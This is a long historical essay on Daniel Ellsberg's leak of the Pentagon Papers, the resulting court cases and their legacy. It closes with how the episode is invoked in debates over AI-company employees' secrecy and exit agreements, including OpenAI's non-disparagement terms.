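# Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers as a precedent for AI whistleblowing

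## The Vietnam study and Ellsberg's decision to leak it, 1967–1971

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of US involvement in Vietnam from 1945 to 1968. He had signed promises never to reveal such material, but broke them because he thought the public was in danger from what it did not know. People concerned with AI companies look to the case because employees there also sign secrecy agreements, and since 2024 some employees have publicly asked when an insider may break one.

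Classified information is information that the government restricts by law to people it has cleared. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to people, inside or outside the organisation, who could act on it.

### The study

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the history in June 1967, when he no longer believed in the war policies he had helped to build. His motive is unclear. He later said that he wanted a written record for researchers. President Lyndon Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, whom he never told about the project, suspected that he wanted ammunition for his friend Robert Kennedy's presidential campaign. As Air & Space Forces Magazine recounted in *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), 36 analysts, half of them serving officers, worked on it under Leslie Gelb, a Pentagon official aged 30. By January 1969 they had filled 47 volumes with about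 3,000 pages of historical studies and 4,000 pages of government documents. Gelb and his superior, Morton Halperin, stamped the result "Top Secret—Sensitive". (The second word had no standing in the classification system. They added it to signal that disclosure could embarrass people.)

Much of the story was already familiar in outline by 1971. The new thing was the paperwork, which let readers set what officials had told the public beside what they had told each other:

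- In 1963 the Kennedy administration professed shock when generals overthrew and killed South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. Two months earlier the US ambassador had cabled Washington that "we are launched on a course" towards the overthrow, with no respectable way back.
- In the 1964 election campaign the Democrats painted the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, as an extremist who would carry the war into North Vietnam. That September John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted a plan for actions likely to provoke an attack, which would supply "good grounds for us to escalate if we wished".
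- In 1965 the White House sent Marines to guard an air base, widened their mission within a month, ordered officials to avoid "premature publicity", and went on denying that anything had changed.
- Johnson and McNamara described the aim of the war as an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. McNaughton, writing privately in March 1965, put 70 per cent of the aim down to avoiding a humiliating defeat, and 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

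Gelb thought people read too much into the study and its secrecy. The restrictions were meant to keep the national security adviser from hearing of the study and getting Johnson to cancel it. Gelb's team interviewed nobody, had no access to White House files, and worked mainly from what McNamara and McNaughton had kept. So the Papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon's civilian leaders wrote, but much weaker evidence of what presidents thought. WBUR's *Key Pentagon Papers Figure Dispels ‘Baloney’ Myths* (2017) reports that Gelb called their reputation as the definitive account "baloney". In a 2018 interview for On the Media's *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers*, he accused Ellsberg of creating a myth that the war was all lies. Gelb granted that there were lies, but said the main lesson was that American leaders from Truman onwards knew hardly anything about Vietnam and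 sincerely believed that the rest of Asia would fall if they lost it.

The two readings are easier to reconcile than Gelb's tone suggests. An official can fully believe the domino theory and still deceive the public about what the Marines are doing. Press coverage at the time also described more than lying. In 1971, Time found "miscalculation, bureaucratic arrogance and deception" in the records. Gelb's objection does have force against the further claim that the truth, told early enough, would have prevented the war.

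### Two ways of speaking out

Ellsberg had the career of a trusted insider. He had a Harvard doctorate in economics, had commanded a Marine company, and had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did most of its work for the Defense Department. In 1964 he became McNaughton's special assistant at the Pentagon. He then spent two years in Vietnam for the State Department and came home convinced the war was hopeless. He worked on Gelb's study for several months in 1967. RAND later held two of the study's fifteen copies, and a reader needed the consent of two of the three officials who had deposited them. When Ellsberg asked for access in 1969, Gelb hesitated, but Halperin persuaded him to agree.

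Ellsberg wanted to influence what the new president, Richard Nixon, would do next, but the study ended in March 1968, before Nixon took office. Largely because of what Halperin had told him, Ellsberg believed that Nixon was secretly preparing to escalate the war, though he had no document to prove it. In his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, he explained that he hoped proof of deception by four earlier presidents would push Congress to question the fifth. He thought that revealing the study would not end the war but might help.

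He also argued openly against the war. In early October 1969 he and five RAND colleagues wrote a letter to the *New York Times* arguing for total withdrawal from Vietnam within a year. RAND's president, Harry Rowen, read the letter, allowed them to send it, and even told them to use RAND letterhead. The *Times* ran a news story about it on 9 October, and the *Washington Post* printed the full text three days later.

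RAND's president had cleared the letter, but about seventy memos came back from a professional staff of roughly five hundred, and all but two or three were hostile. Hardly any of the writers disputed the letter's argument. Many said that they opposed the war too, but complained that the letter endangered RAND's contracts. One told the six signers that they could stake their own jobs, but "you do not have the right to lay mine there as well". Another colleague told Ellsberg over dinner that he would have signed if he had been willing to sell his house and buy a fried-chicken franchise. RAND's secretaries, by contrast, stopped Ellsberg in the corridors to shake his hand. According to *What If Daniel Ellsberg Hadn’t Bothered?*, by the law professor Heidi Kitrosser, RAND told one of the other signers to look for work elsewhere, and the rest reportedly kept their jobs "by [their] fingernails".

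By then Ellsberg had begun copying the study. On the evening of 1 October he walked past RAND's guards with a briefcase full of top secret volumes. His friend Anthony Russo, a former RAND employee, had found a photocopier at an advertising agency owned by Russo's girlfriend, Lynda Sinay. It copied one page at a time. Ellsberg worked through the night, returned the volumes to his safe in the morning, and repeated this for weeks. On the first night two policemen knocked on the glass door because somebody had mishandled the burglar alarm. Ellsberg covered the pile with a blank sheet and let them in.

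Because of the visit, he cut off or masked the "Top Secret" stamps so that a commercial copy shop could make more sets, and he arranged to hide sets in different places so that no single raid could recover them all.

Ellsberg expected to go to prison for life, and put his chance of avoiding that at "maybe one or two in a hundred". He could not remember any leak that had led to a prosecution, but nobody he knew of had leaked thousands of pages before. He planned to name himself as the sole source as soon as an investigation started, to clear the handful of others who had access. He warned his former wife that her alimony and child support would stop. He brought his thirteen-year-old son to help with the copying, so that the boy would remember him as calm and sane when the newspapers called him a traitor. He did not tell Rowen, his closest friend, about the plan, in order to protect him. Prosecutors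 eventually brought charges that carried up to 115 years, but the case collapsed without a verdict.

### Congress first, then the press

Ellsberg initially hoped to make the study public within two weeks, but it took more than twenty months, mostly because he tried to release it through Congress.

Ellsberg preferred to go through Congress because, after talking to a lawyer, he judged that the government was less likely to charge him for giving the papers to a legislator than to a newspaper. He also thought hearings would do more than articles, since senators could subpoena the officials involved and question them with the documents in hand. In November 1969 he took the first batch to J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright was enthusiastic at first but grew afraid of handling stolen secrets, and he declined in December 1970. Three more senators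 turned Ellsberg down early in 1971: Charles Mathias and the liberal Democrats Gaylord Nelson and George McGovern. McGovern was a leading opponent of the war.

The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023) has the fullest account of what came next, drawn partly from a confidential 1971 legal memo. Ellsberg had lent about 1,000 pages to researchers at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, on condition that they neither quote from them nor admit to having them. They gave a copy to Neil Sheehan, a *Times* reporter, without telling Ellsberg. In February 1971 Ellsberg approached Sheehan, who promised not to copy the study but did so in March. Sheehan kept saying that the *Times* had not decided whether to publish, while its reporters were already drafting. Ellsberg learned the truth from someone else at the *Times* the day before the first instalment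 appeared on 13 June 1971.

Ellsberg, who had taken the legal risk, had therefore lost control of when the papers were published. He had kept some control over the contents by withholding from Sheehan four volumes on diplomatic negotiations, which he considered too sensitive for a newspaper, although he had shown such material to Fulbright. The *Times* narrowed the selection further, printing 134 documents with its own summaries, about five per cent of the whole by Gelb's estimate.

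After three instalments, the government obtained a court order that stopped the *Times* from publishing more. Ellsberg went into hiding and began handing out the spare sets he had made as a precaution after the policemen's visit. The *Washington Post* started publishing on 18 June, followed by the *Boston Globe* and more than a dozen other papers, with a new one taking over whenever a court stopped the last.

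### Why insiders stay silent

Ellsberg estimated that dozens and perhaps hundreds of officials had known in 1964 and 1965 that the government was misleading the country into a larger war. None of them told Congress or the public. In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, an essay first published in 2010, he tried to explain why he and the others had stayed silent.

Ellsberg thought officials kept silent mostly because they feared for their careers. An official who talks can lose access, clearance, promotion, job and pension, and the loss of income can harm a marriage or the children's prospects. Prison was for a long time a smaller risk than officials believed, but the other risks were enough to deter them. Yet he doubted that money and rank could explain such complete silence when so many lives were at stake.

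The further explanation is about identity. People in secret work take pride in being trusted, and they earn that trust only after years of vetting and keeping smaller secrets. Promising secrecy is like being admitted to an elite, so breaking the promise feels quite different from breaking an ordinary contract. The promise also brings a duty to lie. When Russo once asked Ellsberg whether he knew anyone with access to the Vietnam study, Ellsberg said no, although the study was in his own safe. He wrote that lying to a close friend "came easy".

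Then there is the odd nature of the promise. Someone who agrees to keep a secret before hearing it cannot know what the agreement will require, or which other duties it will collide with. One might expect such a promise to bind less than one made with open eyes. In practice, Ellsberg observed, people treat it as absolute. No form he signed spelled out that he must stay silent about crimes, or about lies that were getting people killed, and he thought that such wording would have given him pause. (He also admitted that as a young man he would probably have signed anyway.)

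Ellsberg said that insiders fear exile most. Nearly everyone he knew professionally held a clearance, and being friendly towards him could have put it at risk. For at least fifteen years after his trial, all but two or three of his former colleagues from RAND and the government avoided being in a room with him. He also repeated a friend's story about an audience of Harvard freshmen in 1974, in which virtually all raised their hands when asked whether they admired what he had done, but very few did when asked whether they would hire him.

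The RAND memos are better evidence than this account, which is one man's reflection on his own life and relies mostly on cases he picked because silence had prevailed. Other people wrote the memos at the time, and their concern about contracts gives more support to the plainer motive, money. Ellsberg was also startled by how openly his colleagues talked about their incomes. Shame and honour may still have influenced them.

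Ellsberg's case for documents is stronger. A lone witness has to contend with an official cover story, colleagues who will back it up, and a press and public inclined to believe the government. Documents written by the accused overcome all three obstacles, which is also why colleagues treat copying them as the ultimate betrayal, worse than talking. Ellsberg faced this difficulty himself in 1969, when he had only Halperin's word about Nixon's plans and had to rely on documents about earlier administrations. Gelb's complaint points to a limitation, since a partial set of genuine documents can convince readers of more than it proves.

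Ellsberg meant the theory to cover companies too, and he listed silences at Enron, in the tobacco industry, and over the painkiller Vioxx. His model for a corporate leaker was Merrell Williams, a paralegal who copied about 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Those pages supported the testimony of Jeffrey Wigand, a former executive there, and helped win lawsuits on an unprecedented scale. In an interview for Index on Censorship's *Daniel Ellsberg the original whistleblower* (2021), he warned young people signing secrecy agreements with employers that they might someday have no right to keep their word.

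Ellsberg thought whistleblowing was rarer in national security than in private corporations because revealing national security secrets looks unpatriotic, even treasonous, but he offered no figures. If he was right, company employees face a milder form of the same pressure, though his own corporate examples involved years of near-total silence. Company employees also take no oath to the Constitution, so his argument that federal officials' oath overrides any secrecy agreement does not apply to them.

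### Seven years late

On 4 August 1964, Ellsberg's first full day at the Pentagon, Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam in response to what he called an "unprovoked" and "unequivocal" attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Ellsberg knew that both words were false, according to UMass Amherst's account of his life, but he said nothing in public for years.

Ellsberg never regretted the leak. Half a century later, in an interview that Portside republished, he said his "one regret, a growing regret really" was not having released the documents much sooner. In a radio interview reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon Papers leaker encourages US officials to disclose documents*, he said, "I regret that I didn't put out the Pentagon Papers much earlier", and named 1964. The study did not exist then; he meant the top secret papers he already held. In his essay he wrote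 that he, his immediate boss and half a dozen others could and should have taken such papers to Congress in 1964 and 1965 to avert the war.

According to The National Interest's *Secret Papers and Stupid Wars*, Gelb strongly disagreed that public knowledge of what was in the Papers would have prevented the war. If most of the foreign policy world sincerely thought that Asia would fall, exposing the lies would have left the main reason for fighting in place. Nobody can settle this, but Ellsberg's advice depends only on the weaker claim that a warning is more useful before a commitment than after it. His own leak, which dealt with decisions three or more years old, supports that claim.

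In Common Dreams (2011), Ellsberg urged officials who could see new wars coming, "Don't make my mistake. Don't do what I did." He wanted documents released while they were current, "not five or seven, or even two, years after" the decision. Whistleblowers Blog's *Daniel Ellsberg on Whistleblowing* (2018) reports that he also advised insiders to stay in their jobs long enough to collect sufficient evidence. This is in tension with his call for early disclosure, because collecting evidence takes time. He had no formula for choosing the moment, and when an audience member asked for one, he answered, "Don't wait till the bombs are falling."

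## The Supreme Court ruling, the failed prosecution and what followed

The leak led to two court cases that people often confuse. In the first, the government sued newspapers to stop them from printing the Pentagon Papers, and lost. In the second, it prosecuted Ellsberg and Russo for copying and sharing the papers, but the judge ended the trial because of government misconduct. The newspapers' victory set a precedent, but Ellsberg went free without a ruling that later leakers could rely on.

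### The newspapers' case

A prior restraint is a government or court order that blocks publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards. American judges had long seen freedom from such orders as the core of press freedom. According to Kobrick's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019), the government had jailed editors in several earlier crises, but its civilian branch had never before asked a court to stop a newspaper from publishing.

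The Justice Department sued the *Times* in Manhattan on 14 June 1971. The next day Judge Murray Gurfein ordered the paper to stop publishing the documents while he considered the case. On 19 June, after hearing government witnesses in private, he refused to issue a longer ban but kept the temporary one in force for the appeal. In Washington, Judge Gerhard Gesell refused even a temporary order against the *Post*, but an appeal court imposed one, 2–1. On 23 June the Washington appeal court sided with the *Post*, 7–2, while the New York appeal court voted 5–3 to send the *Times* case back to Gurfein for more hearings. The Supreme Court took both cases on 25 June, heard them the next day and decided them on 30 June.

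The government's main difficulty was that no statute authorised an injunction against publication. The Espionage Act, the 1917 law that prosecutors use against unauthorised disclosure of national defence information, provides for punishment but not for injunctions. Section 793(e) makes it a crime for anyone in unauthorised possession of defence documents to "communicate" them. Gurfein doubted that this covered newspapers, because other sections of the Act use the word "publish" and this one does not, and because in 1917 Congress had voted down a presidential power to ban publication. The Solicitor General, Erwin Griswold, therefore relied on the president's authority over foreign affairs and the armed forces. In a sealed brief, government lawyers listed documents whose release might hinder, for example, peace negotiations or talks about prisoners of war.

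The newspapers won 6–3. The unsigned opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) is three paragraphs long. In it the justices recalled that there is a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint, noted that the lower courts had found the government's justification too weak, and added, "We agree." They set no test for future cases. (Accounts of the ruling sometimes give "grave and irreparable danger" as the test, but that was the standard the government had proposed.) For reasons, one has to go to the nine separate opinions, and the six justices in the majority had quite different ones:

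- Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas, thought that courts may never stop the press from publishing news. He called each further moment of the injunctions a "flagrant, indefensible, and continuing violation of the First Amendment".
- William Brennan would allow an order only if the government proved that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea. He applied this even to brief temporary orders, so in his view every restraint in the case had been unlawful.
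- Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. He could not say that of any of the documents.
- Thurgood Marshall set the question of danger aside. Congress had twice declined to outlaw what the newspapers were doing, and he thought the courts had no business supplying the missing law.

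Stewart's test is looser than Brennan's, since it is not tied to wartime emergencies, but both demand near certainty. Under either, a newspaper may print a document that will probably do serious harm. White was in fact "confident" that the most sensitive documents would do substantial damage, and voted for the newspapers anyway. So the ruling was no finding that the Papers were harmless. (Griswold came to think that they were. As Kitrosser reports, he wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication.)

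White also doubted that an injunction would achieve much when so many unauthorised people already had the documents. The spare copies Ellsberg had hidden and then handed out therefore helped the newspapers' legal case as well as helping them publish.

The three dissenters, Warren Burger, John Harlan and Harry Blackmun, complained about the rush. The justices had received the briefs less than two hours before the argument. "We do not know the facts of the cases," Burger wrote, and he blamed the *Times*, which had studied the documents for months and then expected the courts to rule in days. Harlan thought judges should check only that the dispute really concerned foreign relations and that the Secretary of State or of Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable harm, and should otherwise defer to the executive. The complaint about haste has some merit, but the government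 had itself asked for a ban on publication while the courts deliberated, and its witnesses had failed to persuade either trial judge.

### What the ruling left open

White warned the newspapers that they might still face prosecution. Failing to justify an injunction, he wrote, did not mean that the government "could not successfully proceed in another way". He read section 793(e) as covering newspapers, and thought that in a case about documents the government need prove only that the defendant acted knowingly and willfully, not that the defendant intended to injure the country. On his reading, merely keeping the documents could be a crime. Stewart joined this opinion and Burger broadly agreed with it, but Douglas argued that the section did not cover the press at all. The government never charged either newspaper, so the disagreement remained unresolved.

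No justice suggested that the ruling protected the source. Marshall noted that the case did not concern the president's power to discipline employees who disclose information. Stewart wrote warmly about an informed public, but he thought the executive had a duty to protect its own secrets. As a result, a newspaper may be free to print information that an employee may go to prison for disclosing.

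### The prosecution

According to POV, Ellsberg surrendered in Boston on 28 June 1971, two days before the Supreme Court ruled. (UMass Amherst's account gives the same interval but misdates the ruling to 28 June.) A grand jury in Los Angeles had just indicted him. Russo refused to testify against him and spent six weeks in jail for it.

At the end of the year, a second, broader indictment replaced the first and added Russo as a defendant. It is dated 29 December in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Indictment re* (1971) and 30 December in the copy on Famous Trials (1971), a website of court documents. Twelve of its fifteen counts were against Ellsberg: one of conspiracy, five of theft and six under the Espionage Act. The theft and Espionage Act counts carried ten years each and the conspiracy count five, which adds up to the famous 115 years.

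Prosecutors had to piece the case together in this way because the United States has no general law against leaking classified information. Each kind of charge rested on a different theory:

- **Theft.** The documents were government property worth more than $100, and Ellsberg had stolen them, kept them and passed them on. The weak point was that he had put the originals back. His supporters wrote in The New York Review of Books that "nothing had been stolen". To convict, a jury would have had to accept that borrowing a volume overnight to copy it was a form of taking.
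- **Espionage.** Despite the name, these counts required no foreign power. The prosecution used three subsections of section 793, which between them cover receiving defence documents improperly, passing them to someone not entitled to have them, and failing to give them back.
- **Conspiracy.** The crime here was the agreement to do such things, which let prosecutors tie the two men together.

The charges covered March 1969 to September 1970, when Ellsberg and Russo allegedly took volumes of the study and gave them to unauthorised people, according to a July 1972 press report, Papers Past's *Pentagon Papers trial*. None of the charges concerned the *Times*. One theft count was for a single volume that Ellsberg had shown to Lynda Sinay, who owned the photocopier. A conviction would therefore not have directly answered the question that made the case famous, whether an official commits a crime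 by giving the press evidence that the government has deceived the public.

The trial opened in Los Angeles in January 1973 under Judge Matthew Byrne. Time reported that Byrne admonished observers at least four times for falling asleep during weeks of testimony about fingerprints and blocks of text. The government's own conduct then came to dominate the trial.

The defence was already complaining about withheld evidence. Byrne had ordered prosecutors to disclose any electronic eavesdropping on the defendants' lawyers and consultants, and the first disclosure came almost three months late. On 26 April the defence learned of a September 1971 burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, Lewis Fielding. A secret White House unit known as the Plumbers, which Nixon had set up after the leak, had broken in to look for material to discredit Ellsberg. The CIA had supplied disguises and cameras,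 and had written two psychological profiles of Ellsberg.

On 30 April the defence learned from the press that John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, had met Byrne during the trial to discuss making Byrne director of the FBI. Nixon was present on one occasion. Defence lawyers called it an attempted bribe and said it had failed only because the judge would not listen. Byrne said he had refused to consider the job during the trial, but Ehrlichman later testified that Byrne had been eager. Byrne declined to dismiss the case over the meetings.

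The last revelation came in the final 48 hours, after both sides had rested, when the government admitted that an FBI wiretap had recorded Ellsberg's conversations as early as 1969. The government could not find the tapes, logs or authorisations, so neither Byrne nor anyone else could tell whether the prosecution had benefited from the recordings.

On 11 May 1973, the 89th day of the trial, Byrne dismissed all charges and barred a retrial. He said that "the bizarre events have incurably infected the prosecution of this case", but that he would have preferred to see its legal issues argued to the end. He did not rule that the leak was lawful, that the Espionage Act did not apply to people like Ellsberg, or that the public interest was a defence. Ellsberg might well have gone to prison if Nixon's men had not engaged in misconduct.

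### How later cases narrowed the lesson

White had left open the possibility that Congress could authorise prior restraints. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979) the government had such a law, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design no matter who produces it and lets the government seek an injunction. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, based largely on unclassified sources and interviews.

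Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against the article in March. He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical, while technical details of the bomb might help another country build one sooner, and he concluded that this danger met Stewart's test. He weighed the damage to free speech if he wrongly stopped the article against the chance of helping to bring about a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the word "surely" in Stewart's test, because the severity of a disaster doesn't make it more likely. No higher court settled the point. In September another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article, which the court had kept out of print for about six months.

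*Snepp v. United States* (1980) bears more directly on employees. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed in writing to submit anything he wrote about the agency for review before publication. He published a critical book about the American evacuation of Saigon without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled against him, 6–3, without hearing oral argument. It held that he had breached a position of trust and ordered him to hand over all his earnings from the book. He also had to submit future writing for review.

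Stewart and White, who had voted for the newspapers in 1971, were both in the majority against Snepp. Brennan and Marshall joined a dissent by John Paul Stevens, who objected that the Court was enforcing a kind of prior restraint without admitting it. The majority saw a man who had accepted the restriction as a condition of a job. For an insider this matters more than the 1971 ruling does. Snepp lost his money for skipping the review, although nobody had shown that he gave away a secret. (His employer was a government intelligence agency, and the Court's reasoning relied heavily on that.)

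The first real answer to the question Byrne never reached came in the case of Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst who gave satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British magazine. In 1985 the trial judge ruled that the Espionage Act was not limited to classic spying and that a leaker's motive was irrelevant, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Press-related prosecutions under the Espionage Act*. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 1988, and its majority held that the First Amendment did not protect an employee who passed on secret government material. Ellsberg's reasons for leaking would have been irrelevant under the trial judge's ruling.

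### What the leak changed

Kitrosser makes the most careful case that the leak had a lasting effect. She borrows the idea of "social learning" from another law professor, Mark Tushnet, who argues that people remember past governments exaggerating threats, become more sceptical, and so leave later governments less room to overreact. She argues that Americans learned from the Pentagon Papers that officials can use secrecy to hide mistakes and lies, and any government that pursues a leaker now has to explain why this case is different.

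To test this, she looked for decisions by federal appeal courts and the Supreme Court between 1990 and March 2011 that cited the episode in a relevant way. She found 52, and the judges overwhelmingly cited it to support scepticism about secrecy or suppression. She also read 27 American news items and commentaries from August 2010 that compared WikiLeaks, which had just published secret records of the war in Afghanistan, with Ellsberg's leak. Most of those that took a moral position assumed that his leak had been good.

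The evidence is weaker than it looks. The court decisions cited the 1971 ruling by far most often for the presumption against prior restraint, which is the legal point it is authority for. Only five appeal court opinions cited it for the point that governments can abuse secrecy. Nine of the 27 press items mentioned the Papers only to convey how large the new leak was. A better example is from 2000, when President Bill Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a crime to leak any classified information. He quoted Stewart's opinion to explain his veto, though both houses of Congress had passed the bill.

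Kitrosser concedes that there was a long conservative backlash in favour of presidential power, and she quotes David Cole, who thinks that governments have learned only "how to mask the repetition". By early 2011 the Obama administration had prosecuted more leakers than all earlier administrations combined. Kitrosser also writes that no administration after Nixon's sought a prior restraint against the press, but this overlooks the *Progressive* case. Perhaps governments learned from 1971 to go after the source and leave the newspaper alone. Even that restraint has limits. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to an Espionage Act conspiracy in 2024, so no appeal court decided how far the First Amendment protects publishers.

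The leak's effect on the war is harder to find. In 1970, most Americans already told pollsters that military involvement in Vietnam had been a mistake. Whistleblowers Blog notes that after the leak, Nixon won re-election by a landslide in 1972 and the bombing intensified. Ellsberg himself thought a whistleblower had a slim chance of changing policy, but that the chance was worth taking when the stakes were high enough.

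The leak did provoke Nixon. Two of the Plumbers who organised the Fielding burglary, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, went on to plan the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in June 1972. Nixon's attempt to cover up the White House's part in it forced him to resign in August 1974. That November Congress strengthened the Freedom of Information Act over the veto of the new president, Gerald Ford, and later in the decade it set up committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. UMass Amherst also links Nixon's resignation to the end of the war in April 1975, because once out of office he could not keep his pledge to resume bombing in defence of South Vietnam.

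Each link in that chain is plausible, and Kitrosser thinks the Plumbers might never have existed without the leak, but she grants that nobody can know whether Watergate would have happened anyway. If the chain is right, the leak's largest consequence came from the president's overreaction, which Ellsberg had neither planned nor expected. It would be a mistake to count on a similar overreaction to another leak.

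### The "good leaker"

By the end of his life, Ellsberg had become the leaker whom respectable people could admire, and they often compared later leakers unfavourably with him. The Dissenter's *The Myth Of Daniel Ellsberg As The 'Good Leaker'* criticises a *Washington Post* article in which Steven Aftergood, a long-standing critic of government secrecy, gave the reasons for this view. Aftergood argued that Ellsberg had read and understood everything he released, had held back four sensitive volumes, and had accepted the consequences. After Ellsberg died in June 2023, the columnist David Brooks praised him on television for first going "through all the hoops", such as approaching senators. Jonathan Capehart, another commentator, contrasted him with Edward Snowden, who disclosed secret surveillance programmes in 2013 and left the country.

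Ellsberg had rejected this comparison for years. He called Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave WikiLeaks its war records, "my hero". He wrote that Snowden was right to flee and that the value of Snowden's disclosures did not depend on his being in a courtroom. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which Ellsberg co-founded, says he stayed in 1971 because he expected to be out on bail and able to publicise the Papers, an option it says later defendants have lacked. Ellsberg also advised "don't go through channels", because he said doing so only marks you as a troublemaker.

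Ellsberg also said he had withheld the four missing volumes so that the government could not use their release as an excuse to break off peace talks, and not to protect names, as is usually claimed. The documents he released contained thousands of names, including that of a clandestine CIA officer. He was somewhat worried about including the officer's name, but he feared officials would claim that any deletion hid a good justification for the war.

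Ellsberg's admirers are right about much of what he did but often wrong about why. He went to Congress partly because it seemed legally safer, and he stayed because it was useful. Their argument still has force, because a leaker who reads the material first and leaves some of it out is less likely to hurt bystanders, whatever the motive. Ellsberg's loyalty to Manning and Snowden does not show that their disclosures were equally careful. But he had the stronger argument against the idea that a good leaker proves a just cause by standing trial, because after *Morison* a defendant's good motive was no defense to the charge.

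In 2021, aged 90, Ellsberg released more classified documents, hoping to be prosecuted so that he could challenge the Espionage Act in court, but the government never charged him.

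## How the precedent entered the AI debate, 2022–2024

Ellsberg said little about AI. In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, he named it, alongside nuclear weapons and climate change, as a reason not to be confident that humanity would survive. His son Michael later said that he had no opinion on whether AI would end in catastrophe. The comparisons come from other people, and one of the earliest was not about the leak.

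### The nuclear planner and the AI race

When Ellsberg joined RAND in the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies were predicting that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, enough to destroy most US bombers on the ground. He and his colleagues thought they were working to save the world. He doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he didn't join RAND's generous plan. In 1961 a new secret estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, against about forty American ones. In *The Doomsday Machine*, his 2017 book on nuclear planning, Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working so hard on an illusory threat.

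In 2022 some people working on AI risk took this story as a warning to themselves. They recognised their own long hours, secret insight and sense of mission in it. They feared that well-meaning researchers would one day back a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) because they believed China was about to get there first. If that belief was mistaken, the programme would only bring the danger closer. They advised researchers to find out whether the rival is really racing, to be wary when officials use secrecy to shut out doubters, and to remember that a crash programme needs its experts' consent.

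This fits a hidden government project better than it fits companies that publicly launch competing products. It also raises a problem for whistleblowing, because the RAND analysts were sincerely alarmed insiders with secret information, and they were still wrong.

In late 1968, when Henry Kissinger was about to become Nixon's national security adviser, Ellsberg warned him about clearances above top secret. Someone who receives them, Ellsberg said, soon stops learning from anyone who lacks them, because he keeps wondering what the other person would say if they knew what he knows. People who discuss AI safety online have shared this warning, along with a former White House aide's 1968 account of how the Johnson administration tamed its dissenters by giving them a regular hearing and then carrying on as before. One former OpenAI employee recognised this treatment of dissenters from their time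 at the company, and thought the effect Ellsberg described might follow as secrecy increased. This is one person's impression, but it concerns the people who might otherwise speak up.

The direct comparison between the leak and AI employees came later, in November 2025, when Shapira interviewed Michael Ellsberg in *Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*. Ellsberg argued that AI company staff owe the public a warning if internal estimates show much more danger than company leaders admit. Shapira said that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024, had shown "a little piece of the kind of heroism" that Daniel Ellsberg had.

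### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build AGI responsibly. OpenAI expected him, like other departing staff, to sign a general release that included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life and, as the legal research group LawAI notes, covered criticism based on public facts. Another clause made the agreement secret, so people who signed could not explain their silence.

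The penalty made these terms unusual. OpenAI paid its staff partly in share-like units. Kelsey Piper of Vox, in the first report on the agreements, quoted by Willison, wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the units they had already earned. Kokotajlo understood that he had 60 days to sign. Vox later found that OpenAI had given some people only seven, though it extended the deadline when they objected.

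OpenAI had a further hold over people who kept their units. Its shares did not trade on any exchange, so staff could sell only in rounds that the company arranged. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter from June 2024, quotes CNBC's finding that in at least two rounds former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. The company could also buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" whenever it liked. This worried people who had been required to tell the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when granted. (OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell at that price.)

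Kokotajlo refused to sign. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, reports that this put about $1.7 million of his equity at risk, while AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives a figure of nearly $2 million. According to The Decoder, he said the equity was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he was hired, which barred him from revealing non-public information.

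Leopold Aschenbrenner also refused to sign. OpenAI had fired him shortly before equity worth close to a million dollars was due to vest, and offered it to him if he signed. He turned down a payment for silence, whereas Kokotajlo faced losing what he had already earned, though Shapira treats the two cases as the same.

The terms became public because Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that he had declined to sign. Piper's report followed in mid-May. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed by the clause: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published documents signed by executives, which Gizmodo read as evidence that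 Altman did know. Altman had signed the incorporation papers that allowed the company to take equity back. His signature proves that he approved this power, but it doesn't prove that he knew how staff were using it in exit negotiations.

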